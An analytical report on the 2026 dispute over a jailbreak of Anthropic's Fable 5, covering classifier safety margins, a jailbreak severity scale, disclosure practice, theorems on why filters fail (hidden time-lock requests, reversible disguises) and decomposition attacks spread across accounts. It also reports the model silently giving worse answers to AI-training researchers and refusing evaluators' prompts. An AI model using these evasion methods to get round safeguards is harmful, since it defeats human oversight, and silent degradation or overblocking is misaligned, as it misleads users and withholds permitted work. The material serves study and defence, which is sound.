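The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it, which required finding the flaws. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for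 testing the repairs.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) adds that in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its first statement, on 12 June, the company had mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

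Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed letter", a notice that Anthropic needed a licence to export either model. US law treats giving controlled technology to a noncitizen as an export even inside the country, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

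Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic had also promised him that it would work with the government on protocols for future models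 and inform it of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### What each side counted as a failure

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons in a post on X, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" when he refused. Sacks considered a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon serious almost by definition, and he pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one.

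An administration official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because they didn't exceed the level Mythos had set. Another source familiar with the government's thinking said the government would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, but that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated.

Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, which may have been another reason for the suspension. It was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their conversations. Evidence that the group had used the jailbreak would explain the hurry much better than Amazon's report does, but the government hasn't published any.

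Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what an attacker would gain from it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but said the directive didn't follow one. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

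Moussouris went further and denied that Amazon had bypassed anything. People who defend software need a model that can fix it, explain why the fix matters and write tests to confirm that the fix works, and in her view Fable had done that.

Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so their signatures are better evidence of how much they value the model than of what the report showed. The signatories also claimed that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as better than every other model. Their narrower claim that other models could do the kind of code review in Amazon's report fits Anthropic's tests.

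Those tests couldn't show whether the technique would also work on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, because weaker models could also find the flaws that Fable found for Amazon. If it did, Sacks would be right that the guardrail had failed, even though the answers Amazon got gave attackers nothing new. A tester could check by collecting flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss, then using the technique to see whether Fable reveals them. *Redeploying Fable 5* states that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities but doesn't describe such a test.

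Some critics suspected that the argument about safeguards was a pretext. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused contract terms allowing the military to use its models for all lawful purposes. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the order. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

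### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

After Fable returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list has four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test its security; developing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows are legitimate |
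| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging; repairing simple or known flaws; installing patches; responding to an attack | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

The classifiers block so many low-risk requests because Anthropic has set them to block anything that doesn't look clearly safe. The blocked requests that are probably harmless make up what Anthropic calls the "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

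An invented example shows how a margin protects against jailbreaks as well as ordinary mistakes. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and all truly harmful requests score at least 80. A jailbreak disguises requests so that they score 20 points lower. If the classifier blocks everything from 75 upwards, a harmful request that would have scored 80 now scores 60 and gets through. If it blocks from 50 upwards, it still catches that request, and the jailbreak helps only with requests that would have scored between 50 and 70, which are probably harmless. However, the lower threshold also blocks requests scoring between 50 and 75 from people who aren't trying to evade anything.

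Anthropic uses this picture to distinguish three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one unlocks only behaviour in the margin or, sometimes, ambiguous behaviour just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considers all the Fable jailbreaks reported by 30 June to be minor.

The code that demonstrated an exploit is hard to classify under this scheme. Anthropic puts finding flaws in the high-risk category only if other widely available models would miss them, but it lists exploit development there without that condition. By that list, Fable's classifiers should have blocked the code. Anthropic can reply that a demonstration every other model could write isn't dangerous, or that a defender needs one to test a repair. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on what other models can do and on the circumstances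 of the request, and a tester can't determine either from the category alone.

The timing also weakened Anthropic's position. When Amazon tested Fable, Anthropic had said publicly that its safeguards were cautious and would catch some harmless requests, but it hadn't yet published the four categories. An outsider who saw Fable refuse one request and then do much the same work for another couldn't have known that Anthropic regarded the refusal as optional. If a developer announces its margin before release, testers can report breaches of the margin separately from breaches of the core. A developer that describes the margin only afterwards may seem to be moving the boundary to fit the result.

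### The new classifier and the fallback model

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases Fable may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique. *Redeploying Fable 5* doesn't state how many attempts Anthropic made or whether they included new variations by people trying to get around the classifier. Researchers from CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had restricted the model because its safeguards had reportedly failed. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of those safeguards.

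Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no figure, so outsiders can't weigh this increase against the 99%. At launch, the safeguards had triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the increase in false positives supports the second half of her prediction. She complains in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. Large organisations may get access to Mythos, but most organisations that need help will never qualify and will have to accept a weaker model whenever the classifier triggers.

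That weaker model, which developers call a fallback model, is Claude Opus 4.8. When Fable's classifiers flag a request, Opus answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user. People with harmless questions usually still get something useful, which makes a large safety margin easier to tolerate. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The arrangement depends on the fallback model being too weak to do much damage, so Anthropic would have to check this again if it replaced Opus 4.8 with a stronger model.

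The fallback also makes the new classifier less significant than it appears from the 99% figure. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so a user whose request is blocked may get much the same answer from Opus unless its own safeguards intervene. For the tasks in Amazon's report, the change does little to hinder attackers or defenders. The change matters more if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws that Opus can't find, but the published tests don't show whether it would.

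Fallback also makes a model harder to evaluate. At launch, Fable silently gave worse answers to people who asked for help training advanced AI models. Researchers objected so strongly that Anthropic soon switched to an announced fallback, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts. Even then, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on one test, ProgramBench.

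The same confusion can affect reports of jailbreaks. According to Kovacs, when a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable, Anthropic replied that Fable hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Red-teamers who test a system with a fallback model need to record which model gave each answer, or they may count an answer from the weaker model as a failure of the stronger one's safeguards.

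### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that developers and governments needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It gives expert-level help, or makes experts much faster, with severe consequences |
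| Breadth: how many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much work turns it into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain it | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

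The first and third axes involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on how much hacking skill the model supplies. The score falls if only some of the model's answers work and an expert has to pick them out. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill the attacker needs in using language models.

The sum of the four scores determines which of five levels the jailbreak receives: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

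Assessors can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't fix the problem soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other known ones. The ban on lowering the level prevents a company from dismissing a high score after calculating it, but a company that wanted a low rating could still give low scores on the axes.

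Anthropic's examples include a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, rated CJS-4, and help with a type of database attack that common tutorials already explain, rated CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

Amazon's finding would probably also rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence. It was easy to reproduce, but if weaker models can do the same work, the capability gain is zero and the other axes don't count. If Sacks was right that the technique unlocked the abilities of Mythos, the capability gain would be high, and the technique's ease of use would raise the rating further. The scale wouldn't have settled the argument in June, but it would have directed both sides to a question they could have tested, which is what the technique could do beyond other tools.

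Because the scores are added, a point for being easy to find counts as much as a point for capability gain, so a well-known jailbreak of modest value can score the same as a closely guarded one that helps experts attack a power grid. Assessors can correct this by raising the second rating, but then the result depends more on their judgement than on the calculation.

### Why the same output can score differently

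A jailbreak's rating can fall as other tools improve, even if the model does the same thing. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in Log4j, software that a huge number of programs use to log their activity. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when it became public, the assessor would assume that no other tool could have found it. The capability gain would be large, and the assessor would go on to score the other three axes. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so if a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0.

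This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds. Blocking one model from finding a flaw does little good if an attacker can find it with a free scanner, and the block may stop a defender from repairing the flaw. But the rating doesn't measure how dangerous the flaw is. A flaw can do much of its damage after it becomes public, while many organisations still haven't installed the patch. By then, the rating for finding it would already have fallen.

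A moving baseline also makes each company's rating depend on its competitors. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models become less severe on the scale, even though the world has become more dangerous. It would be worse if assessors counted what competitors' models can do when jailbroken. Two companies with equally capable models and equally serious jailbreaks could then each cite the other's model and rate their own jailbreak at zero. Assessors can avoid this by counting only what other models do without a jailbreak. Anthropic did so on 12 June, when it said that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

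Ratings can also become too low over time. A technique rated CJS-0 on today's model may still work on a much stronger successor, where it could unlock abilities that no other tool offers. Developers would need to repeat the assessment with each new model. A government that used the scale to decide when to intervene would need to know the date of each rating and which tools the assessor had used for comparison.

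### Who should do the rating

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) welcomes the scale but objects to leaving it with the companies whose models it is used to assess. Software makers would face the same objection if they ran the system for rating flaws in their own products. The article suggests handing the work to an established industry body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer, a founding member of that project, admits to a bias.

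The dispute over Fable shows how much the choice of assessor can matter. Anthropic asked Moussouris to review Amazon's report, and she was well qualified, having helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. But Kahn recounts that an unnamed source told Axios the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that choosing her might have made matters worse. The government would have found it harder to dismiss a reviewer it had accepted in advance.

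Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber draws a warning from the history of CVSS. For years, US federal agencies decided how quickly to repair flaws using its basic severity score, which did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine was open to the internet. Researchers found that choosing repairs by severity score alone worked about as well as choosing them at random. The government has since replaced these rules with a method based on more of the circumstances.

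A jailbreak rating could have the same weakness. A technique that may produce only text from a customer-service chatbot could cause immediate damage when used on an AI agent that controls a company's servers. The four axes don't directly measure what the model can access. A developer can't know how every customer has set up its model, so each customer would have to adjust the rating itself. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most organisations never adjusted their CVSS scores.

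In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, also in the style of CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists its criteria as capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's scale. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so its proposal could save governments from translating between companies' separate ratings. The proposal doesn't answer the objection about independence, because the Forum represents companies whose models it would rate.

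### How people report jailbreaks

A rating system can cover only the jailbreaks that someone reports, and reporting one is often difficult. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, if they have such programmes at all.

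Google relies on buttons inside its products that let users mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the jailbreak that produced it. SpaceXAI directs researchers to an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from responding, because a record of known risks could later help someone prove negligence.

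Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks must sign agreements that forbid them to discuss their findings without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed the problem. The agreements also don't make clear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. Each company grades the reports by criteria that participants can't see, and it has an interest in giving low grades because it likes to announce that its model withstood outside testing.

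There is good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until the company can fix it, because publishing it sooner would help attackers. Software security has long used temporary embargoes, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a few months to fix it, and can then publish. No similar arrangement governed Amazon's report. It's unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, and Anthropic says the government gave it 90 minutes to take the model down. An embargo wouldn't suit every case, because attackers can use a serious jailbreak immediately. A severity rating could help set the deadline, with hours for a critical jailbreak and weeks for a minor one.

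Anthropic has since opened a channel for reporting Fable cyber jailbreaks that is much closer to the older practice. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference in coverage to pressure from the suspension, since weapons jailbreaks are hardly less dangerous than cyber ones. Anthropic has also promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

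Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to publish its grading criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by one standard, alert all the affected companies and relevant government bodies at once, and publish figures on how long repairs take. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre. The tool is at an early stage, and companies can still choose whether to respond.

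## Whether harmful behaviour can be specified well enough to verify

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards had failed partly because nobody had defined failure beforehand. Engineers call such a definition a specification, and they distinguish two checks that involve it. Verification establishes whether a system meets its specification, while validation is a judgement about whether the specification captures what people want. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies this distinction to AI, drawing on experience with aircraft and other critical systems. A chatbot's developer has trouble with both checks, because verification needs a precise specification.

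### A braking controller and a chatbot

In an invented example, an engineer specifies that a car must brake fully whenever the distance to an obstacle ahead is no more than

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the car's speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes take hold and *a* is how quickly they slow the car. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the distance is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. The car can measure its speed and the distance, so the engineer can prove that the program brakes in time for every possible combination of readings, including those that nobody tested.

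The specification may still be wrong. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the car needs 60 metres to stop. The controller would start braking 35 metres from a stationary obstacle, as specified, and hit it at about 51 km/h. Verification wouldn't reveal this mistake, but a test on a wet track would, and the engineer could then correct the specified distance.

Specifications can be hard to write. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a developer who wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, including what the recipient does with it. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

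In practice, developers rely on approximate definitions. Anthropic's rules for its classifiers and its four categories of cyber use are written in ordinary language, which a learned model has to interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues place this kind of specification at level 2 on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete account of everything people might want). Anthropic can measure how often its classifiers agree with labelled examples, but the labels depend on somebody's judgement of what the rules mean.

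### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tried to prove in *LLM Censorship* that no filter could detect harmful behaviour perfectly. They start with requests for computer programs, where the harm lies in what a program does when it runs. They use Rice's theorem (1953), which says that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

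The proof shows that a perfect filter could solve a problem already known to be unsolvable. A filter that could always determine whether a program would delete a user's files could also determine whether any program that deletes nothing would ever finish running. Adding a final instruction to delete the files creates a new program that deletes them if and only if the original finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether a program will finish for all programs.

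The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. They point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that makes mistakes, or one that approves only programs it can prove harmless. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, makes this point about a similar argument. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and engineers verify much more complicated programs. A filter that rejects everything it can't verify would be safe in this sense, but it would also reject many harmless programs.

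Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem, which does not require unlimited memory, concerns filters that classify a model's output by its meaning without seeing the request. It applies when the model can disguise text in any reversible way a user describes, and when disguised harmful text counts as harmful if the user can undo the disguise. Under these conditions, a filter that has no information about which disguises the user can undo must block every output or none.

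A reversible rule can turn any harmful text into any harmless text of similar length. A filter that receives only the harmless text can't determine whether the user will reverse the rule, so it has to block the text. The same argument applies to every other harmless text.

This proof allows some disguises that would be useless to an attacker. For example, a rule that turned a particular weather report into a particular weapon recipe would have to contain the recipe, so anyone who had the rule wouldn't need the model. Real attackers need a disguise they can choose without knowing the answer, such as encryption. Encrypted text usually looks like nonsense, and a filter can block much of that without affecting many users. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the strict result doesn't cover a filter that checks both the request and the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. They didn't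 study filters that use a model's internal activations.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that a disguised request can look like ordinary text. Its main theorem concerns prompt filters that run much faster than the model and can't see its internals during use. For any source that produces enough different innocent prompts, there is a model and a method of generating prompts that get harmful answers from it, and no such filter can tell these prompts from the innocent ones.

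The theorem depends on the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In a toy version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The person who set the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2 to the power 1,024. Because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, the setter can replace 1,024 with its remainder after dividing by 60, which is 4, and get the answer from 2⁴ = 16.

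The shortcut is fast even when the number is hundreds of digits long and the puzzle requires a billion squarings. Cryptographers assume that anyone who doesn't know the factors has to do the squarings one after another, and that extra computers wouldn't help. A quantum computer could break this kind of puzzle, but cryptographers have built others meant to resist quantum computers.

In the proof, the puzzle's answer is the key to an encrypted harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. Text generators use random digits to choose among likely next words, so a generator given these digits writes an ordinary-looking prompt. The specially constructed model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden request. The filter has too little computing time to solve the puzzle, so it can't detect that the prompt contains a hidden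 request.

If a filter can't distinguish these harmful prompts from innocent ones and lets through 99% of the innocent ones, it must let through about 99% of the harmful ones too. Accepting some misses therefore doesn't help against these prompts.

But the theorem only proves that such a model exists, and Ball and colleagues accept that their model's behaviour is contrived. An ordinary chatbot doesn't search every prompt for a hidden puzzle, so an attacker would have to tell it how to find one, and a filter could read those instructions. The theorem is therefore more worrying for a company that puts filters around a model it doesn't trust than for a developer that trained its own model. Two further theorems cover models that cooperate with attackers through secret or public keys, and these models defeat even filters with far more computing power.

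Ball and colleagues reply that attacks which look artificial in theory often turn up later in practice. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed contrived until thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. That is a good reason for caution, but a proof about specially built models cannot support their broader conclusion that no filter outside a model can make it safe.

Their main theorem also does not rule out output filters. A hidden request may get past the prompt filter and still produce readable instructions that an output filter would recognise. A separate theorem shows that output filters can fail too, even if they have more computing power than the model. In that proof, whether a text is harmful depends on a message hidden inside it, and neither the model nor the filter has access to the rule that decides. This is a reasonable description of advice whose consequences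 nobody can foresee, but a poor one of plain instructions for making a weapon. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

### Harm spread over several requests

Even a filter that classified every exchange correctly could let through a harmful project. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and combine them afterwards, which researchers now usually call a decomposition attack. Glukhov and colleagues compare it to an Isaac Asimov story in which robots that may not harm people still poison someone, because each robot's part seems innocent to it.

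Suppose a harmful project needs answers to five questions, and each month 1,000 of a service's million users ask each question for ordinary reasons. A rule applied to one exchange at a time has to treat the attacker's question like the same question from anyone else. Blocking any one of the five would stop the project but also refuse about 1,000 legitimate users a month.

Whole accounts provide much better evidence. If people's interests were independent, an ordinary user would have a one in a thousand trillion chance of asking all five questions. Interests aren't independent, and a working chemist might well ask all five. But if there were 20 such chemists, the company could review each of their accounts by hand.

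*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that decomposition attacks were much harder to detect than jailbreaks. Jailbreak prompts tended to resemble questions that models refuse, while the separate parts of a decomposed task mostly resembled harmless questions. A monitor that recorded each user's requests consistently did better than one that judged each sequence alone. Attackers could make detection even harder by mixing in harmless requests.

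An attacker can also spread the requests over accounts that the company can't connect. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same capabilities. Each policy could refuse no more than 1% of the harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a refusal limit, including one that was given the exact operation each request was for.

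A better classifier wouldn't have solved this problem, because that policy already had perfect information about each request but lacked information about which requests belonged together. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a fixed attack without retries, the best possible balance between security and usefulness depends entirely on how harmless requests for the same capabilities are grouped. They suggest linking identities reliably, making new accounts costly or controlling how people use the answers. A developer could also accept more refusals in the most dangerous fields, as Anthropic at first did for biology in Fable 5.

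Glukhov and colleagues note that decomposition also requires the attacker to know which parts to request and how to combine them. A novice may not know this, although the model might supply the outline. The method therefore seems most useful to the skilled attackers whom several developers' threat models leave out.

Monitors may also be able to intervene before the last part of a decomposed task. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), an AI agent working through such a task typically does smaller harmful things, such as obtaining login details, several requests before the end. Reading a user's whole history gives a monitor more evidence, but nobody can give it a complete list of projects to look for, because the set of harmful intentions is, according to the same paper, "unknowable in advance".

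### Guards simple enough to trust

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely more on measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar approach to safety. In their tradition, engineers must understand almost completely any component on which safety depends. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby would trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems they call guards.

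Emergency braking can act as a guard on an AI system that drives a car. The AI chooses the route and steers, while the guard checks only whether the car is about to hit something. Engineers can specify and verify the braking rule without knowing how the AI makes its decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish assured guards, which have strong evidence behind them, from unassured ones.

The braking rule depends on knowing the distance to an obstacle, but the car first has to detect the obstacle, often with learned software. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards will depend on AI in this way. They suggest combining different kinds of detector and dividing the conditions of use into small, well-understood sets to limit how much the AI has to be trusted.

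A guard is easier to verify on a car than on a chatbot. A tester can use a tape measure to check whether there is an object 35 metres ahead of the car. A chatbot's misuse classifier labels texts as harmful or harmless, and a tester can check those labels only against other people's judgements. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that guards on chatbots can't be strongly assured.

A learned classifier can still be a useful guard. It has a narrower job than the model, and a developer can test and retrain it separately. But the developer can claim only what the attack tests support, which is much less than an engineer can claim for a verified braking rule.

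The approach works better when the guard controls an action. For example, a guard on an AI agent that pays a company's bills might allow transfers only to approved accounts and only up to £5,000 a day. The guard doesn't take the conversation as input, so these limits hold however badly the agent behaves, even if it has been jailbroken. The company would need another guard to stop the agent from emailing the customer list to a stranger. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous information, the harmful act happens later and somewhere else, where the developer usually has no guard.

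In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the shift in focus from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". Focusing on safe use suits a hospital or bank that knows what it wants a model to do and can build guards around that task. It is harder for a developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public, because the developer doesn't know most of the uses.

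Feakins and colleagues find a related weakness in AI safety cases. They criticise the template by Goemans and colleagues for citing evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack without arguing why the evidence establishes that claim. To make that argument, a developer would have to explain what counts as a cyberattack and why the tests represent it.

In older practice, engineers first list hazardous events and their possible sources. They then estimate the risk of each, decide how to control it, and keep revising the list until the system is retired. An AI developer that worked this way might limit what the model learns about weapons during training, and so rely less on a filter to recognise dangerous questions.

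Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning successful safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to fit a particular system and change with it. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development.

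This approach would catch some problems earlier, but it doesn't provide the missing specification of harmful behaviour. In its case study, one of the two hazardous events is a model's capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers can see from this what to worry about, but they still can't determine which chemistry answers a classifier should treat as contributing to the event.

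### Writing the specification anyway

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to write formal specifications despite the difficulty. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

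Formal verification is attractive mainly because a proof can cover inputs that no tester has thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. People wouldn't have to understand the AI system or even the proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that was very hard to find.

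Their examples vary greatly in how easy they are to specify.

| Task | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program into another language | The new program does the same as the old one and lacks listed kinds of security flaw | The permitted inputs and what an attacker can do |
| Driving a car | A ranked set of rules for safe and lawful driving | The car, the roads, the weather and other road users |
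| Helping in the home | The robot does its chores and no harm comes to anyone | Different homes and the robot's physical limits |

For code translation, the original program supplies much of the specification. The car is harder to specify, but Dalrymple and colleagues propose that it check its assumptions as it drives and switch to a simpler backup system if they stop holding. The household robot is difficult for the same reason as the chatbot, because its specification uses the word "harm" without defining it.

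A proof's reliability also depends on the accuracy of its world model. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved for *n* steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99% if the error chance is 1 in 100,000 per step, but only about 37% if it is 1 in 1,000.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the world model a range of possible human behaviour and requiring the proof to hold for all of it. This makes sense for a car, which should avoid a pedestrian whatever the pedestrian does, within reason. But a chatbot's possible users include poisoners, so a guarantee that held for every user would stop it from telling a nurse which dose of a drug is dangerous. The chatbot could help the nurse only if the developer knew who was asking, and the guarantee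 would then depend on the developer's identity checks.

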